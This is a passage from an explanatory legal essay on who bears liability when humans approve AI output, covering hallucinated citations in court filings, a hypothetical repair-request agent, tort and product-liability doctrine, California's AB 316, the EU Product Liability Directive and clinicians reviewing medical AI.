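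The duty to check is also settled. American lawyers who sign a court filing are responsible for it, whichever tool they used. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that contained two fictitious citations. The brief's author denied using generative AI to write the section they appeared in, and the court never established where they came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court removed the citations, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI.

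Reviewers still have a duty to check the output of specialist tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI tools made for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Checking a citation costs little compared with the risk, even on a rough calculation. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, a one-minute look-up costs $5. Suppose that one citation in 100 is invented, that filing it leads to a $3,000 penalty, and that the look-up catches 95% of inventions. Each look-up then avoids an expected $28.50 in penalties. It would be worth its cost as long as at least about one citation in 570 was invented, even without counting the harm to the client or the court's wasted time. Many invented citations probably escape notice, which lowers the expected penalty, but a lawyer can hardly use that to justify skipping the check.

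The $3,000 is the median amount in American cases involving lawyers, according to Vaquill, a legal-data company that analysed researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. The largest amount was $110,204. The figures include legal fees as well as fines. Vaquill counted 14 such cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

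Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database contained 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, who have less training and often can't afford a lawyer, so the case for blaming them is weaker. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The quarterly total fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin largely attributes to better AI tools. The database includes only decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference, so nobody can use it to calculate how often lawyers miss an invented case.

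Courts have imposed heavier penalties than fines. In September 2026 a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). These sanctions enforce duties to the court and don't require proof that a client lost anything. They are good evidence that courts consider the failure to check unreasonable, but a client suing for negligence would still have to prove causation and damage.

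Even large firms with strict rules make this mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a prominent Wall Street law firm, wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion it had filed on 9 April. In mandatory training, the firm tells its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". It wrote that its AI policy had not been followed and that a separate review of citations had also missed the errors. The list attached to the letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion, although the firm attributed some of the mistakes at least partly to people. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the problem.

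*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission website, goes much too far in treating this incident as proof that no human review can catch AI errors. Human lawyers on the other side caught these errors, and Sullivan & Cromwell did not claim that its own lawyers had followed the procedure and still missed them. The incident is better evidence that a policy and a training course don't ensure that anybody looks up the cases. By the standard of reasonable care, somebody at the firm should have caught the invented citations.

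### When there is more to verify

The argument against lawyers is weaker for errors that are harder to detect. Hicks points out that AI can cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't establish, which a lawyer discovers only by reading the case. It can also concede a point needlessly, and only someone who knows the dispute is likely to notice. If better tools stop inventing cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of these kinds.

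Agents also produce more to check. Suppose an agent drafts ten briefs a day, each with 40 citations. Looking up all 400 citations at one minute each takes six hours and 40 minutes, and reading the cited cases at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours. Software can do most of the looking up, because the non-profit behind the free look-up tool also offers an automated version that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. The reading is harder to delegate, unless the lawyer is willing to trust another AI system with it.

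Volume alone doesn't excuse a lawyer who controls what gets filed. If each check is worth the time it takes, so are 400 checks, and a firm that can't make them should file fewer briefs. A junior lawyer who receives ten briefs in the morning and has to approve them by evening has a better excuse, and is in much the same position as the caseworker with 300 proposals.

One court has already been more lenient with a lawyer who had little opportunity to review a filing. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

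Errors that are easy to check for can still get through when people don't check consistently. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that about 147,000 of those from 2025 were to works that don't exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these. A reader can often look up a reference in a minute, but a journal that relies on unpaid reviewers to look up every reference will probably catch fewer fake ones than a journal that runs an automated check on each submission.

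For much of what agents produce, reviewers have no equivalent of the public court records in which a lawyer can look up a case. They can't look up whether a new piece of code is safe or whether an analysis used the right method. An expert may spend hours checking and still miss the error. A company that compares a reviewer of this work with a lawyer who cited an invented case should have to name the source the reviewer could have consulted and estimate how long that would have taken.

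## Whether a reviewer's failure excuses the developer and the deployer

Sometimes the reviewer should have caught the error. The defence then depends on its last premise, that this failure excuses the companies. In law it usually doesn't, although it can reduce what they pay.

In a hypothetical case, a firm that manages apartment buildings uses an AI agent to sort repair requests. When a resident reports a broken boiler flue, the agent mistakes the report for a duplicate of a neighbour's complaint about cold radiators and proposes closing the report. Dora, who approves closures, has both reports on her screen. They list different apartment numbers, and she has plenty of time to compare them, but she approves the closure without reading either. The boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and the resident suffers injuries that a court values at $1 million.

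Dora was plainly careless. But the developer knew from its own tests that the agent sometimes merged reports from different apartments, and a simple rule comparing apartment numbers would have prevented it. The management firm could have sent every report about a boiler straight to an engineer. Either precaution would have protected the resident even if Dora had approved everything.

The last premise matters only if the company failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product. Otherwise, the company has done nothing that needs an excuse, so it doesn't need to blame Dora.

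### When a later failure breaks the chain

The developer could argue that Dora's approval came between its mistake and the injury. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause. If the event was so extraordinary that holding the first party liable would be unfair, it becomes a superseding cause, and the first party is not liable. Courts mostly decide this by asking whether the event was foreseeable, and other people's carelessness usually is foreseeable.

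New York's highest court applied this reasoning in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a poorly protected roadworks site. He hit a worker, and hot enamel from a kettle burned the man badly. The contractor argued that the driver's negligence had broken the chain of causation. The court disagreed because a car entering the site was the very danger that a proper barrier would have guarded against, and the contractor could be liable without having foreseen the seizure.

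A developer that relies on a human to catch its agent's errors is in much the same position as the contractor. The obvious weakness of that arrangement is that the human may miss one. After most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, any developer would struggle to call a careless approval unforeseeable.

The chain of causation is more likely to break when the later person acts deliberately. If Dora had understood the danger and closed the report out of spite, the developer would have a much better argument. OpenAI is making a related argument in a Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it is much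 easier to predict that a reviewer will click through a prompt than that a user will commit a mass shooting.

American courts also sometimes hold that the duty to prevent a harm has passed entirely to somebody else. Suppose the developer had told the management firm about the merging fault, and the firm had agreed to switch off automatic matching until the fault was fixed, but then forgot. The developer could reasonably have relied on that promise. This is probably the best version of the last premise, because the firm knew about the specific danger, could remove it and had agreed to do so, whereas Dora knew only that agents make mistakes.

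### The last clear chance

Many people will still feel that Dora is to blame, because she was the last person who could have prevented the injury. An old legal rule gave some weight to that feeling. English and American courts once refused any compensation to injured people whose own carelessness had contributed to the harm, but they softened this rule with an exception that became known as the "last clear chance". In the English case *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a wagon ran over a donkey whose owner had left it on a public road with its front feet tied. The owner could still recover the donkey's value, because the wagon's driver could have avoided the animal by driving with ordinary care.

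The defence that "the human should have caught it" uses reasoning similar to that of the last-clear-chance rule, but for the opposite purpose. The rule mainly helped careless victims get compensation from a defendant, whereas a developer that blames Dora wants to avoid compensating a victim who did nothing wrong.

Most American states also no longer need the rule, because they have adopted comparative fault, as California did in 1975. A jury now assigns each careless party a percentage of the fault. If the resident had ignored her own carbon monoxide alarm, a jury might assign her 10%, and she would recover $900,000. In many states, an injured person who was mostly at fault recovers nothing, and a few states, including Virginia and Alabama, still refuse compensation to almost anyone who was careless at all.

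Under comparative fault, Dora's last chance to catch the error is a reason to increase her percentage of the fault, but not to reduce everyone else's to zero. In 2025, a Florida jury likewise divided the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and an inattentive driver.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose the resident was not at fault, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the management firm (the deployer), 30% to the developer and 20% to Dora. These percentages are invented, and juries have no formula for setting such percentages. If Dora is an independent contractor and each party pays only its own share, the firm owes $500,000, the developer $300,000 and Dora $200,000.

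If Dora is the firm's employee, the firm owes $700,000. An employer has to pay for the harm its employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. So a deployer that tells an injured person "our employee should have caught it" gives that person a reason to make the deployer pay. The defence may still help the deployer in a newspaper or a disciplinary hearing. In court it is more useful to the developer, because the deployer has to pay for every percentage point of fault that the jury moves from the developer to Dora.

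A deployer might try to avoid this by using contractors as reviewers, which could reduce its share from 70% to 50%. But courts look at how much control a company has over the work as well as at what the contract calls the worker. A contractor who works through the deployer's queue, on its screen and by its rules, may count as an employee. Even if the reviewer counts as a contractor, the deployer would still owe its own 50%.

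Under joint and several liability, the resident can demand the whole $1 million from any one of the parties, which can change the result a great deal. Whoever pays can then claim the others' shares from them. The table covers the case where Dora is an employee with no money of her own.

| | Each party owes only its share | The resident can claim the whole from any party |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | Resident receives $1 million: $700,000 from the deployer and $300,000 from the developer | Resident receives $1 million, and the companies end up with the same split |
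| The deployer is bankrupt and uninsured | Resident receives $300,000 from the developer | Resident receives $1 million from the developer, which cannot recover the deployer's $700,000 |

Joint liability determines who bears the loss when a liable party can't pay. It doesn't make the developer any more blameworthy. A developer that was 30% at fault can fairly object to paying for the whole loss, but in the table's last row the only alternative is that the resident, who did nothing wrong, loses $700,000.

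Some states compromise. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the resident's loss were economic and $400,000 were for pain and suffering, the developer would owe $720,000, which is the full $600,000 plus 30% of the $400,000.

Joint liability can also hurt reviewers. Nobody would pursue Dora for $1 million, because she doesn't have it. An outside professional with good insurance, such as the accountant who approved an agent's payments, is a more attractive target and might have to pay everyone's share of the damages despite being 20% at fault.

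Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since a company that hired human writers would be liable for their inaccuracies. The management firm would then be liable for the bad closure as if a clerk had made it, and Dora's failure would matter only within the firm. This view is attractive because a company shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by replacing a person with software. But employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness, and courts would need a way to decide when an agent's mistake counts as careless. They could perhaps ask whether a competent clerk would have merged the two reports.

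### Why a warning may not be enough

The resident could also bring a product liability claim against the developer. She would have to show that the product was defective, and a design can be defective even if its maker was careful. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm, while others ask whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. In Dora's case, the alternative design is the rule comparing apartment numbers, which would have been cheap to add and would have addressed a problem the developer already knew about.

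Designers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse. A car should protect its passengers in a crash even though nobody is supposed to crash it. Approving a closure without reading it is a misuse of the approval screen, but a very predictable one.

The developer might reply that its screen told Dora to read every report before approving it. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), a case about a sanitation worker injured by the compacting blade of a garbage truck, the highest court of Massachusetts held that a designer can't escape liability with a warning if a slight change in design would prevent serious injury. The reason is practical. People forget warnings or stop noticing them, whereas a guard over a blade works for tired people too. A warning is appropriate for the risk that remains after reasonable design. (In medicine, makers of drugs and devices can often satisfy the duty to warn by warning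 the doctor, who stands between them and the patient.)

The alternative design has to be reasonable overall. If comparing apartment numbers left thousands of true duplicates open and delayed urgent repairs, the developer could argue that the change would have made residents less safe. For some errors, no better design may exist yet, and human review may be the best precaution available.

### Is an AI agent a product?

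American courts haven't settled whether these rules apply to software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially. Judges consulted its scores but made the release decisions themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, but only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in its conversations.

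That case won't produce a ruling from a higher court, because Character.AI settled. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, also reports that courts have refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. Section 230 is the American law that shields internet companies from liability for what other people post.

An agent that closes repair requests or deletes databases seems easier to treat as a product than a chatbot is, because the harm comes from what it does and not from ideas it expresses. But developers often supply agents as an online service that they change every few weeks, so agents look less like products such as boilers or cars. If a court decides that an agent is a service, the injured person can still sue for negligence but has to prove that somebody was careless. Product liability is also little help to people who lose only money, since American courts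 generally reserve it for physical injury and property damage.

### What California has barred

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars the opposite excuse, "the AI did it". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". In the boiler case, neither company could use this defence against the resident. Dora probably couldn't either, since she also used the agent.

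Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". The developer can therefore still blame Dora, though it may not blame its agent. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would use it to exclude evidence of other people's fault. An amendment in September 2025 clarified that defendants could present such evidence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, gives no example of a defendant who had won with the excuse the bill would bar. The statute therefore probably changes few results for now, although it prevents companies from spending years testing that excuse in court.

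A developer can't argue that the agent merged the reports on its own initiative, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the merger. If an agent does something very strange, those two arguments will be very similar, and courts will still have to distinguish them. The foreseeability argument won't help this developer, because its own tests had revealed the fault.

### Europe's new product liability rules

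The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) defines software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but if an update substantially changes an agent, the new version counts as a new product.

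Article 13 is the most important provision for the defence. An "act or omission of a third party" that contributed to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation. If the apartment building were in Europe and the agent were defective, the resident could claim her full loss from the developer despite Dora's carelessness. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the management firm under national law.

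The developer would therefore have to raise Dora's role earlier, when the court decides whether the agent was defective. It could argue that it sold the agent for use with human review, so nobody was entitled to expect the agent to be safe without that review. This argument has some force, because courts must consider how a manufacturer presents a product and how people can be expected to use it. But in the directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, the European Union states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes that come from "a lack of concentration", a description that was written about machinery operators but also fits Dora.

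The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. An AI system can make this very difficult, so the directive contains several presumptions, all of which the defendant may try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
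- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- In technically or scientifically complex cases, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The resident could show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the agent works. She would still need evidence that a defect is likely, such as the developer's test results.

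The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its deleted production database, and Ben's tenant could not claim merely for losing her payments and her flat.

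Nor does it make a company liable just for using somebody else's agent. The management firm would count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use or put its name on it. Otherwise, the resident would have to sue the firm under national law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again.

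Each country also has to write the new rules into its own law. Germany's version covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so an Austrian resident may have to wait for the full benefit of the new rules.

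### Users who could have checked

In a case widely reported in June 2026, a German court considered whether Google could avoid liability by pointing out that users can check its AI summaries. Two related Munich publishers had complained about summaries that appeared above Google's search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the summary answered yes and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. Google's system had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and it cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

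Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, accepted in its judgment of 28 May that users might be able to check the summary, but held that this does not normally free anyone from liability for a false statement. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, and a publisher can be liable for such a headline even if the article corrects it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The same objection applies to developers who sell an agent as a way to save labour and then argue that the customer should have redone the work.

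Following the links might not have helped much. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that even when the answers were correct, Google's linked sources did not support 56% of them.

The ruling is of limited use to someone suing over Dora's mistake. Dora had a duty to check, whereas the people searching Google were not assigned, paid or trained to check the summaries, and the judges found that they usually had no reason to. The court was also deciding whether to order Google to stop making the statements, which does not require fault under German law. It did not award damages or divide them between careless parties. Google had also failed to compare the summary with its sources even after the publishers complained.

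The broader principle, that a false statement is still the company's even if someone else could discover it is false, may still apply to supervised agents. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal, so a higher court may rule differently. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify".

Air Canada had already tried the same argument against a customer. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that Moffatt should have followed its link to the correct policy. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses recounts that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages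 and fees. Because Moffatt was himself the injured person, his failure to check could in principle have reduced his compensation. The Munich publishers had not used the summary and could not have checked anything before it appeared.

### How contracts move the loss

Developers often write the defence into their terms, through "as is" clauses or by making the user responsible for everything the agent does, as Amazon does with Kiro. They may also require an indemnity, a promise by the customer to repay the developer for claims that other people bring.

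Courts usually enforce such terms between two businesses. If the management firm had promised to indemnify the developer for all claims arising from the firm's use of the agent, the developer could pass its $300,000 share on to the firm. The firm would then bear the whole $1 million, although the jury put 30% of the fault on the developer. This may be reasonable if the firm paid a lower price in exchange for taking the risk. The indemnity also gives the developer less reason to add the rule comparing apartment numbers, which the firm can't add itself.

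The developer's terms probably don't bind Dora. When an employee clicks "I agree" at work, the "user" who assumes full responsibility is ordinarily the employer. The clause moves the loss from one company to another and doesn't make the employee liable for all of it.

The resident never agreed to these terms, so they generally don't limit her claim. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a man bought a car for his wife under a contract that limited the maker's obligations to replacing defective parts. The steering failed and she was hurt. New Jersey's highest court let her recover, although she had not signed the contract, and refused to enforce the limit because it was against public policy. Under the European directive, too, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves, and a larger manufacturer can agree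 not to reclaim the money from a small software company.

Contract terms are riskier for people who accept them directly. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from their AI agents. The new directive would not help such a customer recover the money, so the outcome would depend on the contract, consumer law and banking rules. If the resident's lease contained a waiver, the management firm could try to rely on it, but American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of liability for personal injury in essential services such as housing.

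An indemnity is also useful only if the company that gave it can pay. If the management firm went bankrupt and the law made the parties jointly liable, the resident could still collect $1 million from the developer, which would be left with an unpaid claim against the firm.

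## Clinicians who approve the output of medical AI

An endocrinologist doing a thyroid ultrasound sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags the same spot as highly suspicious for cancer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ, uses this example to show how hard it is to supervise medical AI. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy or operation. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the tool was right, she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment.

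A patient harmed by needless surgery could also sue, so the doctor takes a legal risk either way. She cannot simply hold the case back, as a caseworker can with a proposal to stop a tenant's payments, because doing nothing is still a medical decision.

### The medical standard of care

A doctor can be wrong without being negligent, so her position is somewhat better than it sounds. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor gave less care than a competent doctor would have given in the circumstances. Jurors without medical training usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side. Common medical practice is strong evidence of what is reasonable, but courts rely on it less than they once did.

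English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him neither a relaxant drug nor physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether these precautions were necessary, and the hospital won. Under *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) made explicit that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that its defenders can't justify.

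The endocrinologist could probably defend either choice under these rules. She isn't negligent for reading the image as a cyst, even if it was cancer, as long as responsible specialists would have read it the same way and she can name the features that persuaded her. Ordering a biopsy isn't negligent either if responsible specialists would have wanted one after such a flag. She is more likely to be found negligent if the image pointed clearly one way, or if she can't explain what she did.

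Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average accuracy would not be enough to give an English doctor a duty to follow an AI system. The tool must also be lawful and suitable for the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which publishes clinical guidelines, must have endorsed it, or doctors must generally rely on it. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made its recommendation. Even then, she may depart from the advice for a good clinical reason.

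In Berz's view, a doctor who follows an endorsed tool is ordinarily acting reasonably, unless she uses it on patients it wasn't designed for or other evidence contradicts its result. Some tools highlight the part of a scan that most influenced the result, and if that part has nothing to do with the suspected disease, she should investigate further.

Average accuracy can also mislead a doctor about a single result. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have cancer. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and the test flags nine of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 healthy women, so only nine of the 98 flagged women, or about 9%, have cancer.

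A doctor who ignored every flag would be correct for 91% of the flagged women but would miss nine of the ten cancers. The sensible response to a flag is usually another test. To decide whether a cyst needs one, the endocrinologist has to know how often the tool's flags are correct in patients like hers. She can hardly work that out at the bedside, so the developer or the hospital has to tell her.

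### When a warning to the doctor is enough

A manufacturer ordinarily has to warn people its product might hurt. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, American courts apply the learned intermediary rule, under which an adequate warning to the doctor can replace a warning to the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the risk against the alternatives, and can explain the risk better than a leaflet can.

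Suppose the maker of the thyroid tool tells doctors that it often mistakes one type of cyst for cancer. A patient who has a needless operation would then struggle to sue the maker for failing to warn her. She could still argue that her doctor ignored the warning. She could also argue that the tool's design was defective, because the rule covers only warnings.

Relying on a doctor to act on a maker's warning is reasonable when the warning contains something she can use. She can use a drug label that names a dangerous combination to identify which patients are at risk. A notice to "verify all outputs" gives her no information about the patient in front of her, and it would be hard to justify calling her a "learned intermediary" when the maker has given her so little information. American courts have decided few cases about AI in medicine, so it isn't clear how specific a developer's warning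 has to be.

### Why clinicians should answer for the decision

Doctors have accepted a duty to the patient that the developer usually hasn't. The state lets only licensed people practise medicine, and it can take the licence away. This protects patients, who would lose part of that protection if a doctor could avoid responsibility by saying that the software made the decision. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be ready to explain either following or rejecting them.

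A doctor may also have information that the system lacks. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommends insulin based on a diabetic patient's electronic record. The doctor might decide against it after talking to the patient about their circumstances and wishes. If a doctor who knows that a patient can't safely inject insulin approves the recommendation anyway, it is hard to see why the developer should take all the blame.

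*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but argue that somebody still has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and take responsibility for the outcome. In *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), the oncologist Johnetta Blakely similarly insists that the physician must make even the final click that places a high-stakes order.

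According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. In its guidance, the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it.

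Doctors want this authority too. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of respondents to a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. A profession that demands final authority can't reasonably disown every decision it makes. But this authority doesn't give doctors control over the tool. The endocrinologist can have the final say about a cyst without knowing what images the developer trained the system on.

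### Doctors as "liability sinks"

Lawton and colleagues argue that a doctor can absorb legal liability for an AI recommendation, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine, without having had much say in how the system reached it. Their idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but it concerns legal liability more than reputation, and they explain why claims end up with the doctor.

Product liability claims are expensive because the patient has to identify a defect in the product and prove it. In 2024, stand-alone software did not appear to count as a product under the relevant law in England and Wales. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer can also be held liable, so the patient can expect to collect the money. The doctor could try to recover a share from the developer, but would face the same problems of proof, and the developer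 may have excluded such claims by contract.

Developers also have a commercial reason, besides safety, to keep a doctor in the process. Lawton and colleagues point out that bringing a system to market as clinical support is cheaper and quicker than bringing it to market as a diagnostic tool. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules, on conditions that include letting clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations.

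The word "sink" somewhat exaggerates the financial risk to an individual doctor, because a hospital or insurer usually pays. But the hospital pays on the basis that the doctor was at fault, and in the United States a malpractice payment made for a doctor is recorded in a national database that hospitals check when hiring. Lawton and colleagues also worry that doctors may become "second victims", who can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient. Doctors often cope by learning from the mistake, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the AI made it.

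In 2026 several papers criticized the arrangement more broadly. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention, and makes those doctors the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't inspect. The experiments in which doctors missed planted errors offer considerable support for this argument.

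Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, add that some harms are invisible to any single reviewer. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers in most patients and 20% in one ethnic group. A doctor who sees five cancer patients from that group each year would expect one miss a year instead of one every two years, and could not notice the difference, however careful they were. A health system that pooled the results of 5,000 such patients would expect 1,000 misses instead of 500, and could find the fault.

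One paper proposes treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving affected communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. It also points out that clinicians in many poorer countries see too many patients for constant human oversight to be realistic. Requiring a doctor to check everything there could mean that nobody really checks or that patients go without the tool.

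In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) divides the work of making medical AI safe among central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that buys the tool, and the clinician who uses it. Much of this work currently falls to the clinician, who is poorly prepared for it. Price argues that giving the physician final responsibility no longer reflects how medicine works, and asks how standards for AI could allow for differences among the people supervising it.

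A hospital could also reduce the problem by having the AI predict the results of treatments instead of recommending one. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the diabetes system might predict how each treatment would affect blood tests or the risk of a heart attack. The doctor and patient would then discuss the predictions, which is closer to ordinary medicine than checking a machine's answer. This seems fairer to the doctor, but a wrong prediction can also lead to the wrong treatment, so somebody still has to be liable for defective information.

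### Doctors and software makers in court

Few court decisions exist to test whether doctors really are liability sinks. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 American court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. They found that patients struggle to sue developers unless they can identify a specific design defect, not just an error by the software. Federal law also blocks state-court claims over certain FDA-cleared devices.

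In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), doctors used a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the case against the doctors go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licensing agreement gave the doctors the final decision, even though the patient's family was never party to that agreement.

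The doctors may still have been at fault, though. A doctor can ask about family history, which a program may not consider. If these doctors knew the family history or could have learned it with one question, the case against them is much stronger than the case against the endocrinologist.

The defence was less successful in the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), which concerned ordinary hospital software, not AI. In April 2016 a surgeon, Alexandria Booth, removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea. She wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously from that afternoon. At 4:34 p.m. she entered the order, choosing "daily" and "once" from the menus. Without her knowing, choosing "once" moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy.

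The order screen kept showing 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change this. Booth then moved to a list of 30 unsigned orders. The last was the oxygen order, with the correct start time of 10 a.m., but she would have had to scroll across several screens to read every order's details. The software let her sign all 30 together, and she did. Nurses found Taylor's vital signs normal at 5:01 a.m. and missed the check due at about nine. Booth found him unresponsive at around 10:30, and he suffered permanent brain damage.

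Taylor's grandmother settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, and separately sued Cerner, the software's developer, for $50 million. Cerner blamed the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial, partly because the grandmother's experts had not ruled out these other causes. The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. Under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes, and Cerner could not escape liability by blaming others unless it showed that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree".

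Booth was supposed to check the order, and the list she signed showed the right time, as Boranian (2022) stresses on a blog about drug and device litigation. She could therefore have caught the error, and a jury might think she should have. But the earlier screen had given her reason to believe the order was right, and the software made it easy to sign without looking. Another doctor had complained to Cerner in 2009 about a drug order that was delayed until the following morning, and Cerner had responded by displaying the start time more brightly at that doctor's hospital.

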